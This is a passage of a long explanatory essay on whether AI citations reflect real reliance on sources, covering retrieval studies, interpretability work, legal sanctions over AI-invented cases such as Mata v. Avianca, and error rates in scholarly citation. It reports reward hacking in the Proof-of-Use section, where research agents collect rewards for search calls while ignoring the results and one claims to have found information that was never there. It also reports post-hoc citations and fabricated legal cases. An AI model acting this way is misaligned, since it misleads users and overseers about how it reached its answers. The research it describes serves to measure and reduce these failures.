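The third question is also much harder for a program than it looks. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared 200,000 news articles and found that 18.9 percent had a near-copy at another outlet. They then gave language models false claims about invented people. One model, phi4, accepted 21 percent of the claims after one report and 90 percent after three identical reprints under different outlets' names. The model accepted far fewer false claims when the researchers filtered a stream of articles so that it saw only one report from each group of copies.

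However, their first detector compared wording and missed all 600 copies that language models had rewritten. A second test checks whether a report names any people, places or organisations that the earlier one did not. It separated the machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but caught only 17 percent of cases where journalists had used the same source. Three articles based on one press release about a water filter would therefore probably pass as independent.

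When the prompt included a table listing the original source of every report, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1 percent of the false claims instead of 76 percent, but the table made almost no difference to phi4. The Gemini result supports recording what each source depends on.

Several benchmarks now score the standing of sources. Seo and colleagues had specialists rate how suitable each type of publication is for each subject, since a personal blog may be suitable for cooking but not for medicine. By this measure, 27.1 percent of citations were to unsuitable sources, and 30.6 percent misrepresented their source. Models that did better on one measure tended to do worse on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0 percent of the time and distorted 42.3 percent of what it cited, while the figures for Claude Haiku were 30.1 and 12.3 percent. A ranking based only on whether sources support the claims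 would put Claude Haiku well ahead and hide how often it chose unsuitable sources.

Rating types of publication is a crude form of source criticism, because the forged order that Irving used for Dresden would have scored well as an official document. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, instead rate individual pages on eight qualities, including accuracy, objectivity, authority and freshness. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) addresses what historians call tendency by flagging a passage for review if its source has a material interest in the question, even when the passage supports the claim. The flag does not imply that the claim is false.

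*TROVE* labels the relation between source and claim, with a catch-all label for cases such as contradiction. Eight graduate students spent about 510 hours checking labels for 5,199 sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.60 to 0.74 on which source sentences a statement came from, but only 0.49 to 0.62 on the type of relation. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes an older scheme, AttrScore, which separates claims that a source supports from those that go beyond it or contradict it. Neither scheme has a label for an analogy, so a program using them could not distinguish a proper *cf.* from a failed citation.

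Later invalidation has received the least attention. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes metrics that take retractions into account, because scientists often keep citing retracted papers approvingly and AI systems that read the literature may do the same. At least for science, the information is available in the Retraction Watch database, which has well over 50,000 entries. A metric would need to look papers up there instead of relying on the model. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models without web access might never take into account whether a paper has been retracted.

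## The argument that citations do not show how an answer was made

An automatic check of support compares a finished sentence with a page, so a post-rationalised citation can pass it. Some researchers therefore object to judging citations by support alone, because readers may take a citation as showing where the answer came from. In the example of Germany's capital from Wallat and colleagues, a model that answers "Berlin" could have arrived at its citation in four ways:

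| | The page influenced the answer | The model answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports the answer | It names Berlin as the capital, and the model took the answer from it. | It names Berlin as the capital, but the model attached it afterwards. |
| The page does not support the answer | It says only that Bonn is no longer the capital, which helped the model towards "Berlin". | It praises Berlin's nightlife, and the model cited it because it contains the word "Berlin". |

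A good support check catches both cases in the bottom row. It cannot tell the two in the top row apart.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tested for post-rationalisation in Command-R+, a large model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave the model 1,444 questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages for each. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. This time the model also cited the Nixon passage.

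They repeated this with three kinds of document, and discarded cases in which the model's second answer no longer contained the phrase.

| Where they planted the phrase | Cases kept | Model cited the planted document |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

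The abstract's claim that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness" is easy to misread. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that the model cited in the worst of three conditions, and ordinary answers contain no planted phrases. The result for random documents is the easiest to interpret, because adding "Carl Weathers" to a passage already about *Rocky* comes close to stating the claim. Even there, the model cited the Nixon passage alongside the two original ones, so it may still have taken the name from those. The experiment is good evidence that Command-R+ sometimes chooses citations by matching words, but weaker evidence that it answered from memory.

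Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted documents could have supplied the answers. Given only the planted document, the model reproduced its original statement in 14 to 21 percent of cases, although they had expected almost none. Given the documents it had originally cited, it did so in only about 30 to 40 percent. Most planted documents therefore probably did not contain the claim, but the model's answers varied so much that any test of this kind is noisy.

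### Changing a source and asking again

Researchers can test more directly whether a model relied on a source by removing or changing it. Suppose a model answers that cholera killed 212 people in Aldmere and cites Reed's history. A researcher could delete Reed's page and repeat the question. If the answer is still 212, the number may have come from the model's training or from another document. To find out which, the researcher could change 212 to 340 in every document and ask again. If the model then answers 340, it used the documents. If it still answers 212, it probably relied on its training.

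In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) applied this test to six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used 800 factual questions and changed numbers such as dates. Among the claims they could classify, the share that came from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest model to 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the other five models, all from the Qwen family, larger ones tended to use memory more. The four largest models put citations on 89 to 100 percent of their claims from memory, about as often as on claims from the documents.

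These rates depend on how the researchers change the documents. At first, Abbas and colleagues altered the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the right year after its text had been changed to 2029. Correcting this roughly halved the rates. The largest Qwen model kept to its memory in 8.5 percent of cases when they moved dates by two to five years, and in 17.6 percent when they moved dates by more than a century. A page that puts a modern event in the wrong century deserves some doubt, so some of the answers counted as memory may reflect reasonable resistance to a bad source. In about a quarter of cases, the same model gave both the altered and original values and objected that the source looked wrong, much as a careful historian would.

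Abbas and colleagues also found that an entailment model, the usual tool for checking whether a source supports a claim, did no better than chance at identifying whether a claim came from memory or a document. They argue that support checks are bound to miss this difference. That is true of ordinary documents, which agree with the remembered answer. Their test is weaker evidence for it, because the altered documents no longer contained the remembered number, and a careful reader would have noticed.

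Altering documents for every answer takes time, so the researchers also compared ten ways of detecting reliance that don't require it. The best ones measured how much the documents changed the model's probabilities at the disputed word. Given one claim from memory and one from the documents, these methods ranked them correctly about 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Measuring the effect of removing single passages gave the correct ranking about 61 percent of the time. But even the best methods detect whether a model already knew an answer, not whether it used that knowledge. One Qwen model could produce 220 of the answers without any documents, yet it followed the altered page in 191 of those cases.

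Legal citations allow a similar test, because a court's decision is supposed to depend on the law it cites. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked models whether the facts of human rights cases violated Article 8 of the European Convention, on private life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, on torture. The models nearly always named the article they were asked about, but switching articles changed the verdict in only 31 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the model. Rewording the question without switching articles changed it in 14 to 23 percent. An unchanged verdict is not always a mistake, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither.

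In another task, the model had to choose the correct description of what a court had decided. Replacing the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 22 percent of the choices. But the rest of the passage stayed the same, and a good lawyer might not have needed the name either.

### Inside one small model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's smaller models. They told it to cite a document only when it used that document, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. They asked each question twice, once with a sentence containing the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. Immediately after writing "Kampala", the model either opened a square bracket to begin a citation or ended the sentence with a full stop.

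Their method, activation patching, finds out which parts of the model affect this choice. As a model processes text, each part produces numbers called activations. The researchers copied selected activations from one run into the other, left everything else alone, and measured how far the choice shifted:

```
D     = model's score for "[" minus its score for "."

        D after copying − D with unrelated sentence
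score = ---------------------------------------------------
        D with supporting sentence − D with unrelated sentence
```

Suppose *D* is 4 in the first run, with the supporting sentence, and −4 in the second, with the unrelated one. If copying one part's activations from the first run into the second raises *D* from −4 to −2, that part alone restores 2/8 of the difference, so its score is 0.25. Copying activations from the second run into the first shows which parts the model needs in order to cite.

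The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Each contains attention heads, which carry information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word separately. Citing depended on many of these parts:

| Stage | Main parts | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Early | MLP in layer 0 | Adds information to "Uganda" in the document. The model carries this to "Uganda" in the question, which marks the two as a match. |
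| Middle | Many heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 | Pass the match on and combine it with other signals. |
| Late | MLP in layer 16 and a head in layer 24 | Favour the opening bracket over the full stop. |

Disrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60 percent of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10 to 30 percent. Citing seems to require several signals at once. Van Dort and Heuss adjusted the strength of these parts and confirmed that they control citing. Making them 20 percent stronger produced a citation in over 90 percent of the cases where the model had wrongly left one out, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. Adjusting them also had some effect on harder questions with several documents, but the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1 to 2.4 percent.

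The study suggests that whether the model cites a document depends largely on matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the activations at the answer word might be expected to matter, but they were not among the most important. This would help explain why a different model cited a speech by Nixon for the cast of *Rocky*.

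The evidence has two gaps. First, the researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not tell whether answering and citing use the same parts of the model. Second, their unrelated sentences were about other subjects, so looking for "Uganda" was enough to tell the two kinds of document apart. A harder test would use a sentence such as "Uganda exports coffee", which matches the name but does not give the capital. A test of one small model reading single sentences can show that citation may work by shallow matching, but larger models, or models trained specifically to cite, may work differently.

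### Rewarding a model for using its sources

Training can encourage a model to search without using what it finds. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. Developers often reward research agents for calling search tools in the right format and for reaching the right answer. An agent can earn both rewards while ignoring the search results. When the researchers replaced the results with the word "content", an agent called DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and continued. A version trained with extra tools made 94.6 percent of its calls to web search and hardly ever opened a page.

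Under Proof-of-Use, the model has to state after each search whether the results were helpful, and list the identifiers of any it relies on. The training program then tampers with the results at one randomly chosen step and measures how the probability of a "yes" changes from *q* to *q′*:

```
Model said "yes": replace the cited results with unrelated text
                  reward = q − q′

Model said "no":  insert a passage that looks relevant
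                  reward = q′ − q
```

If replacing the cited results lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.2, the model receives a reward of 0.7. If the probability stays at 0.9, it receives no reward, because its verdict did not depend on what the results contained. Other parts of the reward depend on whether the identifiers are real, the cited evidence supports the final answer, and the answer is correct.

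Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way and compared it with DeepResearcher trained on the same tools. On seven question sets, an LLM judge scored its answers 4 to 11 points higher than DeepResearcher's on a 100-point scale. Tampering with two steps instead of one made training more stable and improved the final result. When the search results contained only the word "content", the new model marked them as unhelpful and tried another tool.

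This is promising, but the scores measure whether answers are correct, and the tampering tests the model's verdict on the results rather than its answer. A model could learn to recognise useful documents and still answer from memory. The direct test is to alter the evidence and count how often the final answer changes, as Abbas and colleagues did.

### Claims that come from training data

When a model answers from memory, there is no retrieved document to cite. During training, each document changes the model's parameters slightly, but the parameters do not record which document contributed what. A well-known fact may have appeared in thousands of documents, so it may have no single source. Wallat and colleagues think that such a claim should either carry no citation or name "model memory" as its source. Such an honest answer would score lower on citation recall.

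Pinpoint provenance is an attempt to find the training documents behind an answer. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) define it in *DataDignity* as ranking the documents in a collection by how likely they are to support what a model wrote. To create cases with known sources, they used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist. They trained nine models further on these articles and variants of them, then asked the models questions about the articles' contents. Some variants were decoys that kept an article's subject and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the questions.

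On average, their best method placed a correct document among its top ten suggestions 52.2 percent of the time. Ordinary text search did so 37.3 percent of the time, even when the researchers picked the best of eleven search methods for each model and type of question. The new method reached 77.2 percent on plainly worded questions but only 17.7 percent on indirect ones.

This would be harder with real training data, because companies seldom publish it and the same fact often appears in many places. Li and colleagues also warn that a high-ranking document is evidence of support and "not a definitive causal claim". Much like any other source found after the answer was written, it can help a reader confirm the claim, but it does not establish how the model arrived at it.

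### Scholars also look for sources afterwards

Lawyers often decide what to argue before they search for cases, and some law-review authors leave students to find support for sentences they have already written. A historian may remember a fact from a book read years ago but cite a more convenient book. Many good footnotes are chosen in this way, so post-rationalisation does not by itself make a citation worthless. Someone checking whether 212 people died in Aldmere needs a reliable page that gives the figure, and has little use for an account of how the writer arrived at it.

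This reply is convincing for a single claim with a good source, because whether a page supports a sentence doesn't depend on who wrote the sentence or how. Anthony Grafton also expects a footnote to name the sources the historian actually used, but a reader can check the claim without knowing which sources those were.

A careful scholar, unlike a careless one, is willing to give up a claim when the evidence goes against it. Youtie's papyrologist also guesses first, but then checks the guess against the ink and may have to abandon it. A model that cites a document because it contains the right name has not tested its claim in this way.

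Relying on a source can also lead to a wrong answer. The models that repeated Abbas and colleagues' false dates were using their documents faithfully. It is better to report what the document says and point out that it looks mistaken than to copy it or silently ignore it.

### When reliance matters

Knowing whether a model relied on its sources helps predict how it will do on new questions. Suppose a company tests an assistant on its staff handbook, and every answer is correct and properly cited. The company then raises the holiday allowance from 20 days to 25. A model that reads the handbook should give the new figure, but one that learned the old handbook in training may still say 20. A support check could catch that error once it happened, but the company could not have predicted it from the test results. Altering the handbook during the test, to see whether the answers changed, would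 have revealed the risk.

Reliance also matters when a model cites selectively. A writer who has settled on a conclusion can often find a source that agrees, and each citation may be accurate. In the Irving case, the defence's historians had to compare what Irving cited with what he left out. Someone testing an AI system can also change the balance of evidence. If a model recommends a drug when eight of ten supplied trials favour it, and still recommends it when only two do, the trials it cites are not the reason for its recommendation. A reader who sees only the favourable trials should give them little weight, because the model would have cited favourable trials either way.

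The same kind of test can show how a mistake arose. Suppose a model writes that 212 people died in Aldmere and cites a page that gives 212 as the number who fell ill. The model may have misread the page, or it may have taken a wrong figure from memory and attached the page afterwards. A developer can change that figure on the page to 340 and ask again. If the model now writes that 340 died, it is misreading the page, and the developer needs to improve its reading. If it still writes 212, the error is probably in its memory, and correcting its documents will not help.

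## The argument that trust depends on people who check and answer for the text

Researchers have to alter documents and rerun a model to find out whether it relied on a source, whereas a judge can ask a lawyer and punish a false answer. Some people therefore think that scholarly citation is reliable because someone is accountable for it. Historians, editors and lawyers put their names to what they write, so others can question them, make them correct it and penalise them. On this view, an AI system that copies only the footnotes leaves out the accountability that makes them reliable. Courts offer the best test of this argument because lawyers' duties are explicit and judges have had to apply them to citations that AI invented.

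### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, which asked a federal court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023, Mata's lawyers replied with a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz had written it but wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury. Judge Castel wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that LoDuca, who trusted his colleague of more than 25 years, read the filing for style and grammar but read none of the cases it cited.

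Avianca's lawyers looked up the citations. Two weeks later they told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases and the few they found did not support the claims. Mata's lawyers did not withdraw the filing. The court searched for the cases too, then ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He submitted excerpts that Schwartz had compiled, which ChatGPT had also written.

One of them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a decision of a federal appeals court. It starts as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Varghese, turns into Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". One of the three judges listed sat on a different court, and the citation gave the volume and page of an unrelated case.

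Schwartz admitted that he had looked for the full *Varghese* decision, which was the right check, and failed to find it. He told the court he had assumed that it was unpublished or hard to get, because he never thought ChatGPT could invent a case.

Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He added that the record would have looked quite different if the two lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply or his own orders. Instead they stood by the cases for weeks, and LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

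LoDuca's signature did not keep the false citations out of court. They were discovered because Avianca had a reason to look them up and the judge could demand the originals.

### How legal databases handled the fake cases

Castel attached a copy of *Varghese* to his decision, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services, then imported the full text of the fake case and turned its citations into links to other fake cases. Within a few days, both had removed the text and added disclaimers. They put the fake opinion back as an image with no links.

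Both services now put a warning above any decision that discusses such citations. Westlaw's note explains that AI tools probably generated them and that they do not come from the court. The citations stay in the text, without links. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a new notice, marked with a pink triangle, and planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what kind it is:

- an invented citation
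- an invented case name attached to a real citation
- an invented quotation from a real case
- an invented holding attributed to a real case

When a fake case had a real citation, the software sometimes followed the citation and linked the fake case to a genuine one. Lexis now tries to isolate suspect citations to prevent this.

An editor of an ancient text similarly keeps a spurious line in view but marks it. The treatment of *Varghese* seems to have worked. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times but *Varghese* only once, in a decision disciplining another lawyer over invented citations.

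### What the courts have recorded since

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar at the business school HEC Paris, began his database in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), published on 23 November, gives the latest count, 2,334.

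The categories correspond to three of the five questions about a citation:

| Charlotin's category | What is wrong | Question it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The case, exhibit or legal rule does not exist. | Existence |
| False quotes | The source exists but does not contain the quoted words. | Support |
| Misrepresented | The source exists but does not say what the filing claims. | Support |
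| Outdated advice | A court has overturned the decision. | Reliability |

Most people who file these papers have no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, also found four American entries for judges in 2025 and four more by late July 2026.

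The lawyers mostly work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked at 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that half the firms were solo practices and another 40 percent had up to 25 lawyers. This is partly because small practices dominate the profession. Pfefferkorn also points to heavy caseloads and too little support, which leave a lawyer less time to check. The list also included two firms with more than a thousand lawyers.

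The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, but the counts for recent quarters may still rise as he finds more decisions. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, observed in *Fletcher v. Experian* that the errors are now often false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases. These are harder to recognise than fake cases, so some of the decline could be due to errors that nobody has noticed.

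Every count of this kind includes only the people who were caught. Someone has to notice the false citation, a court has to write about it, and Charlotin has to find the decision, which is easier in the United States because court records are more accessible there. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge warned a man who was representing himself but did not establish whether his brief contained any invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through his checking program, which found at least two instances.

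The counts also say little about whether sanctions deter people, because the use of AI has grown so fast. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Some invented numbers show the difficulty:

```
recorded cases = filings written with AI
                 × share with false citations
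                 × share that courts catch and report

first year     = 10,000  × 2% × 10% = 20
second year    = 100,000 × 1% × 10% = 100
```

Recorded cases rise fivefold even though lawyers have become twice as careful. Nobody knows the real value of any of the three factors. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the recorded cases could be considered a tiny share of American litigation, and Charlotin thinks there are not that many. Still, sanctions have not ended false citations. After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to keep lawyers from repeating the mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive.

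### Penalties and Florida's rule

The heaviest penalties have grown well beyond the $5,000 in *Mata*. The largest that Vaquill found for an American lawyer was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court in that case called it a coverup when a filing dropped the fake decisions but kept the statements of law that went with them. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that one court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in the other side's fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. In June 2026 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, imposed fines of $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practice before it.

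The typical response is much milder. Among the American entries for lawyers that give a dollar figure, Vaquill's median was $3,000. Langham describes "an ongoing crackdown", but her own figures suggest that penalties have become less common:

| American entries | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| Monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Referral to a disciplinary body | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |
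| Filed by people without a lawyer | 308 (59%) | 405 (61%) |

The mix of filers hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the drop. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still waiting for a decision on sanctions, which would explain part of it.

Courts are more lenient with people without lawyers. An early copy of Charlotin's database shows 50 decisions from two weeks in January 2026. Judges gave a warning to 16 of the 28 people representing themselves, but to only 5 of the 21 lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) also reports that New York judges were not imposing big fines on people without lawyers. This leniency seems fair, but it means the threat of punishment is weakest for the group that files most of the false citations.

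Judges also care a lot about how people behave once someone has spotted the problem. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer cited a non-existent case that Bloomberg Law had reported, and the court imposed no penalty because the mistake was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

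Florida has made the duty to verify explicit. Several local courts had begun requiring people to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) replaced these local requirements with one rule, in force since 15 June. Anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, a court can, after giving the signer a hearing, impose anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer demand separate disclosures about AI.

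The new rule treats a false citation the same whether it came from ChatGPT or a careless assistant. Signers vouch for the grounds of their argument only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", but the clause about authorities has no such qualification. That clause clearly requires that the case exist and that the details of the reference be correct. It is less clear whether a real case counts as "accurately cited" when it does not support the sentence, an error the Fifth Circuit now sees often.

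### Who does the checking

Lawyers check each other's citations because they want to win. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* calls reviewing the other side's citations "both a strategic necessity and a professional obligation". Someone reading a chatbot's answer has no opponent to check its citations and seldom checks them alone. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants rarely inspected a reference, and even random links raised their trust. They were responding to how reliable the answers looked, as the accountability argument predicts.

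Even when scientists sign their work, invented references can get through if nobody has a strong reason to check them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Preprint moderators and journal procedures caught only a fraction of them. All of those papers had named authors who could have lost their reputations over an invented reference, so a name on the text is not enough. If courts do better, it is because an opponent reads the citations.

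### A model under an expert's direction

A person can also be involved earlier, while the model is still working on the text. *Constraint Poisoning and Parametric Memory Override* (2026), a preprint on scholarly editing, proposes treating the model as a "surgical assistant" that carries out narrow tasks for a human "lead surgeon". The test case was an 8,000-word manuscript on how nineteenth-century handbooks of homeopathic remedies drew on one another. The work required source criticism to distinguish copied reports of symptoms from independent ones.

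The model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, first read the whole manuscript and listed possible problems, including places where the text treated a later compilation as independent confirmation of an earlier book. The human editor corrected the list. The model then used the corrected list to revise the manuscript in pieces of about 1,000 words. When it followed its instructions without an expert stepping in, it made errors that a fluent revision would easily hide. The last column below suggests what it would take to catch each one.

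| Instruction | What the model did | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "sixty years" between a book of 1830 and one of about 1881 to fifty-one. | Brought in the year 1884, which was nowhere in the text, and calculated 54. | A program that looks for each date in the manuscript |
| The same | Also changed a physician's "fifty years of clinical practice" to fifty-one. | A reader who notices that this number measures something else |
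| Keep the date "c. 1881" as written. | Expanded it to 1879–1891, which is correct but was not in the manuscript. | A program that compares the two versions |
| Mark historical claims that have no source. | Marked examples that do appear in the footnotes of the cited book. | Someone who reads the footnotes as well as the main text |
| Do not describe copying between texts as "convergence". | Replaced the term "editorial convergence" throughout, although it was the manuscript's central idea. | An expert who understands the argument |

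The editors fixed many of these errors by making the instructions more rigid, for example by ordering the model to print the exact characters "c. 1881". The last error also required the expert to overrule the model. This case study covers one manuscript and an old model, so it cannot show how common such errors are today. It does help separate subject knowledge from the threat of punishment, which the accountability argument tends to combine. The editor was useful because he or she knew the subject, and the threat of punishment played no part. LoDuca faced punishment but had not read the cases, and he knew that the colleague he relied on did not practise in federal court.

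### Whether an organisation can answer for a text

A model cannot lose a professional licence, but the company that runs it can lose money and its reputation. Willison quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders on a German ruling that made Google liable for errors in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. By Willison's account, they argue that a company that paid people to write such summaries would be liable for the inaccuracies, so using AI should not excuse it.

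Organisations may even be better placed than individuals to prevent errors, because a company that corrects a fault in its system corrects it for every user, whereas a fine makes one lawyer more careful. If Charlotin is right that better tools explain most of the recent decline, software changes have already done more to reduce errors than fines have.

A company would have to be able to explain how a mistake arose to answer for a text as a lawyer does. Suppose someone points out that its system reported the number of people who fell ill in Aldmere as the number who died. With a log of the pages the system opened, the passages it passed on and the checks it ran, the company could find the step that failed and look for other answers with the same fault. Without a log, it could only apologise and correct that sentence. Such a log would be more reliable than the memory of a lawyer trying to avoid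 a fine.

Companies' own assurances are less reliable. Charlotin has tracked how sellers of legal AI describe their products and found that most of the main sellers overclaimed about hallucinations and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). Meanwhile, Stanford researchers had found invented material in every legal tool they tested. Published error rates would make a company answerable only if someone independent measured them.

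Another weakness of liability is that somebody has to discover the error and care enough to complain. Avianca did, because it stood to lose a lawsuit. A reader who gets the wrong number of deaths in Aldmere will probably never find out, and has lost too little to sue. To find errors like that, a company would have to pay people to check a random sample of its answers.

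## How accurate scholarly citation is

Since the 1980s, researchers have sampled citations from published articles and looked up the sources to see whether they support the claims. A company could run the same check on its AI system's answers. In medicine, which has the most evidence, about one quotation in six is wrong to some degree. Anyone who wants AI systems to cite like scholars therefore has to decide whether to hold them to scholars' actual practice or to the standard scholars are supposed to meet.

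### Medical journals

Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies from 14 countries, whose authors had checked 32,074 quotations.

| Type of error | Meaning | Studies | Rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | The source does not support the claim at all. | 36 | 8.0% (6.4–10.0) |
| Minor | A detail is wrong, but the source does not contradict the claim. | 36 | 7.8% (5.7–10.5) |
| Secondary | The source only repeats a result from another paper. | 18 | 5.3% (3.3–8.5) |
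| Any | | 46 | 16.9% (14.1–20.0) |

The three types add up to more than the total because fewer studies reported them separately.

*Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives several examples besides the abscesses and the Korsakoff patients described earlier. One article cited a paper by Lowe for the claim that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but Lowe wrote about treatment and never mentioned causes. Another article said that its human subjects had less lead in their blood than people with poor kidney function usually have, but it cited a study of rats whose kidneys still worked badly after their blood lead had returned to normal. Both are major errors. Mogull's example of a minor error is an article that reported no association between vitamin A in the blood and later cancer, citing a paper that had found none for breast cancer. That error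 might still matter to a reader concerned about another cancer, such as lung cancer.

The error rate has not fallen in forty years, despite many warnings in journals. Journals with a higher impact factor had only slightly lower error rates. Most of the errors also matter to the articles they appear in. In an earlier study, Baethge rated 21 percent of wrong quotations as highly important to the article's message and only 5 percent as negligible.

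The average hides a lot of variation. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could find a total error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. Some of this comes from the checkers, since deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgement. Seven of the studies measured how well two checkers agreed, using a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average was 0.73. If both checkers reject 17 percent of quotations, that works out as follows:

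```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement   = 0.83² + 0.17²         = 0.72
observed agreement = 0.72 + 0.73 × 0.28    = 0.92
```

Out of 100 quotations, the two checkers would both accept about 79, both reject 13 and disagree about 8. This agreement is high enough to show that the problem is real, but one checker would accept about a fifth of the quotations that the other rejects.

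### Why the estimates differ

Jergas and Baethge's first meta-analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), put the total error rate at 25.4 percent. The later drop to 16.9 percent comes mostly from a change in counting. An article can cite the same reference several times, and many of the original studies divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references. If articles cite 100 references 156 times and a checker finds 25 errors, the error rate is 25 percent by reference but 16 percent by quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recounted the 28 studies in the 2015 meta-analysis by quotation, the rate fell to 17.0 percent.

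The number of quotations is an estimate for 22 of the 46 studies. Those studies have an average error rate of 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for the others, so the true overall rate may be higher than 16.9 percent. Mogull made a similar correction to 15 studies, left out secondary errors where possible, and arrived at 14.5 percent.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and found a total error rate of 25 percent. The journals included *Science* and *Nature*. According to Times Higher Education, about half of the faulty citations were "impossible to substantiate", meaning that no outside source could have supported the claim:

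| Grade | Share of all citations |
|---|---|
| Impossible to substantiate | 12.9% |
| Unsubstantiated | 8.5% |
| Partially unsubstantiated | 3.6% |

For example, some authors described their methods in a single sentence, saying they were the same as in another paper. The cited paper can confirm what those methods were, but not that the citing authors followed them. It is fair to criticize such a sentence as vague, but many researchers would not call it a quotation error. Without this category, the error rate is about 12 percent, which is lower than in medicine.

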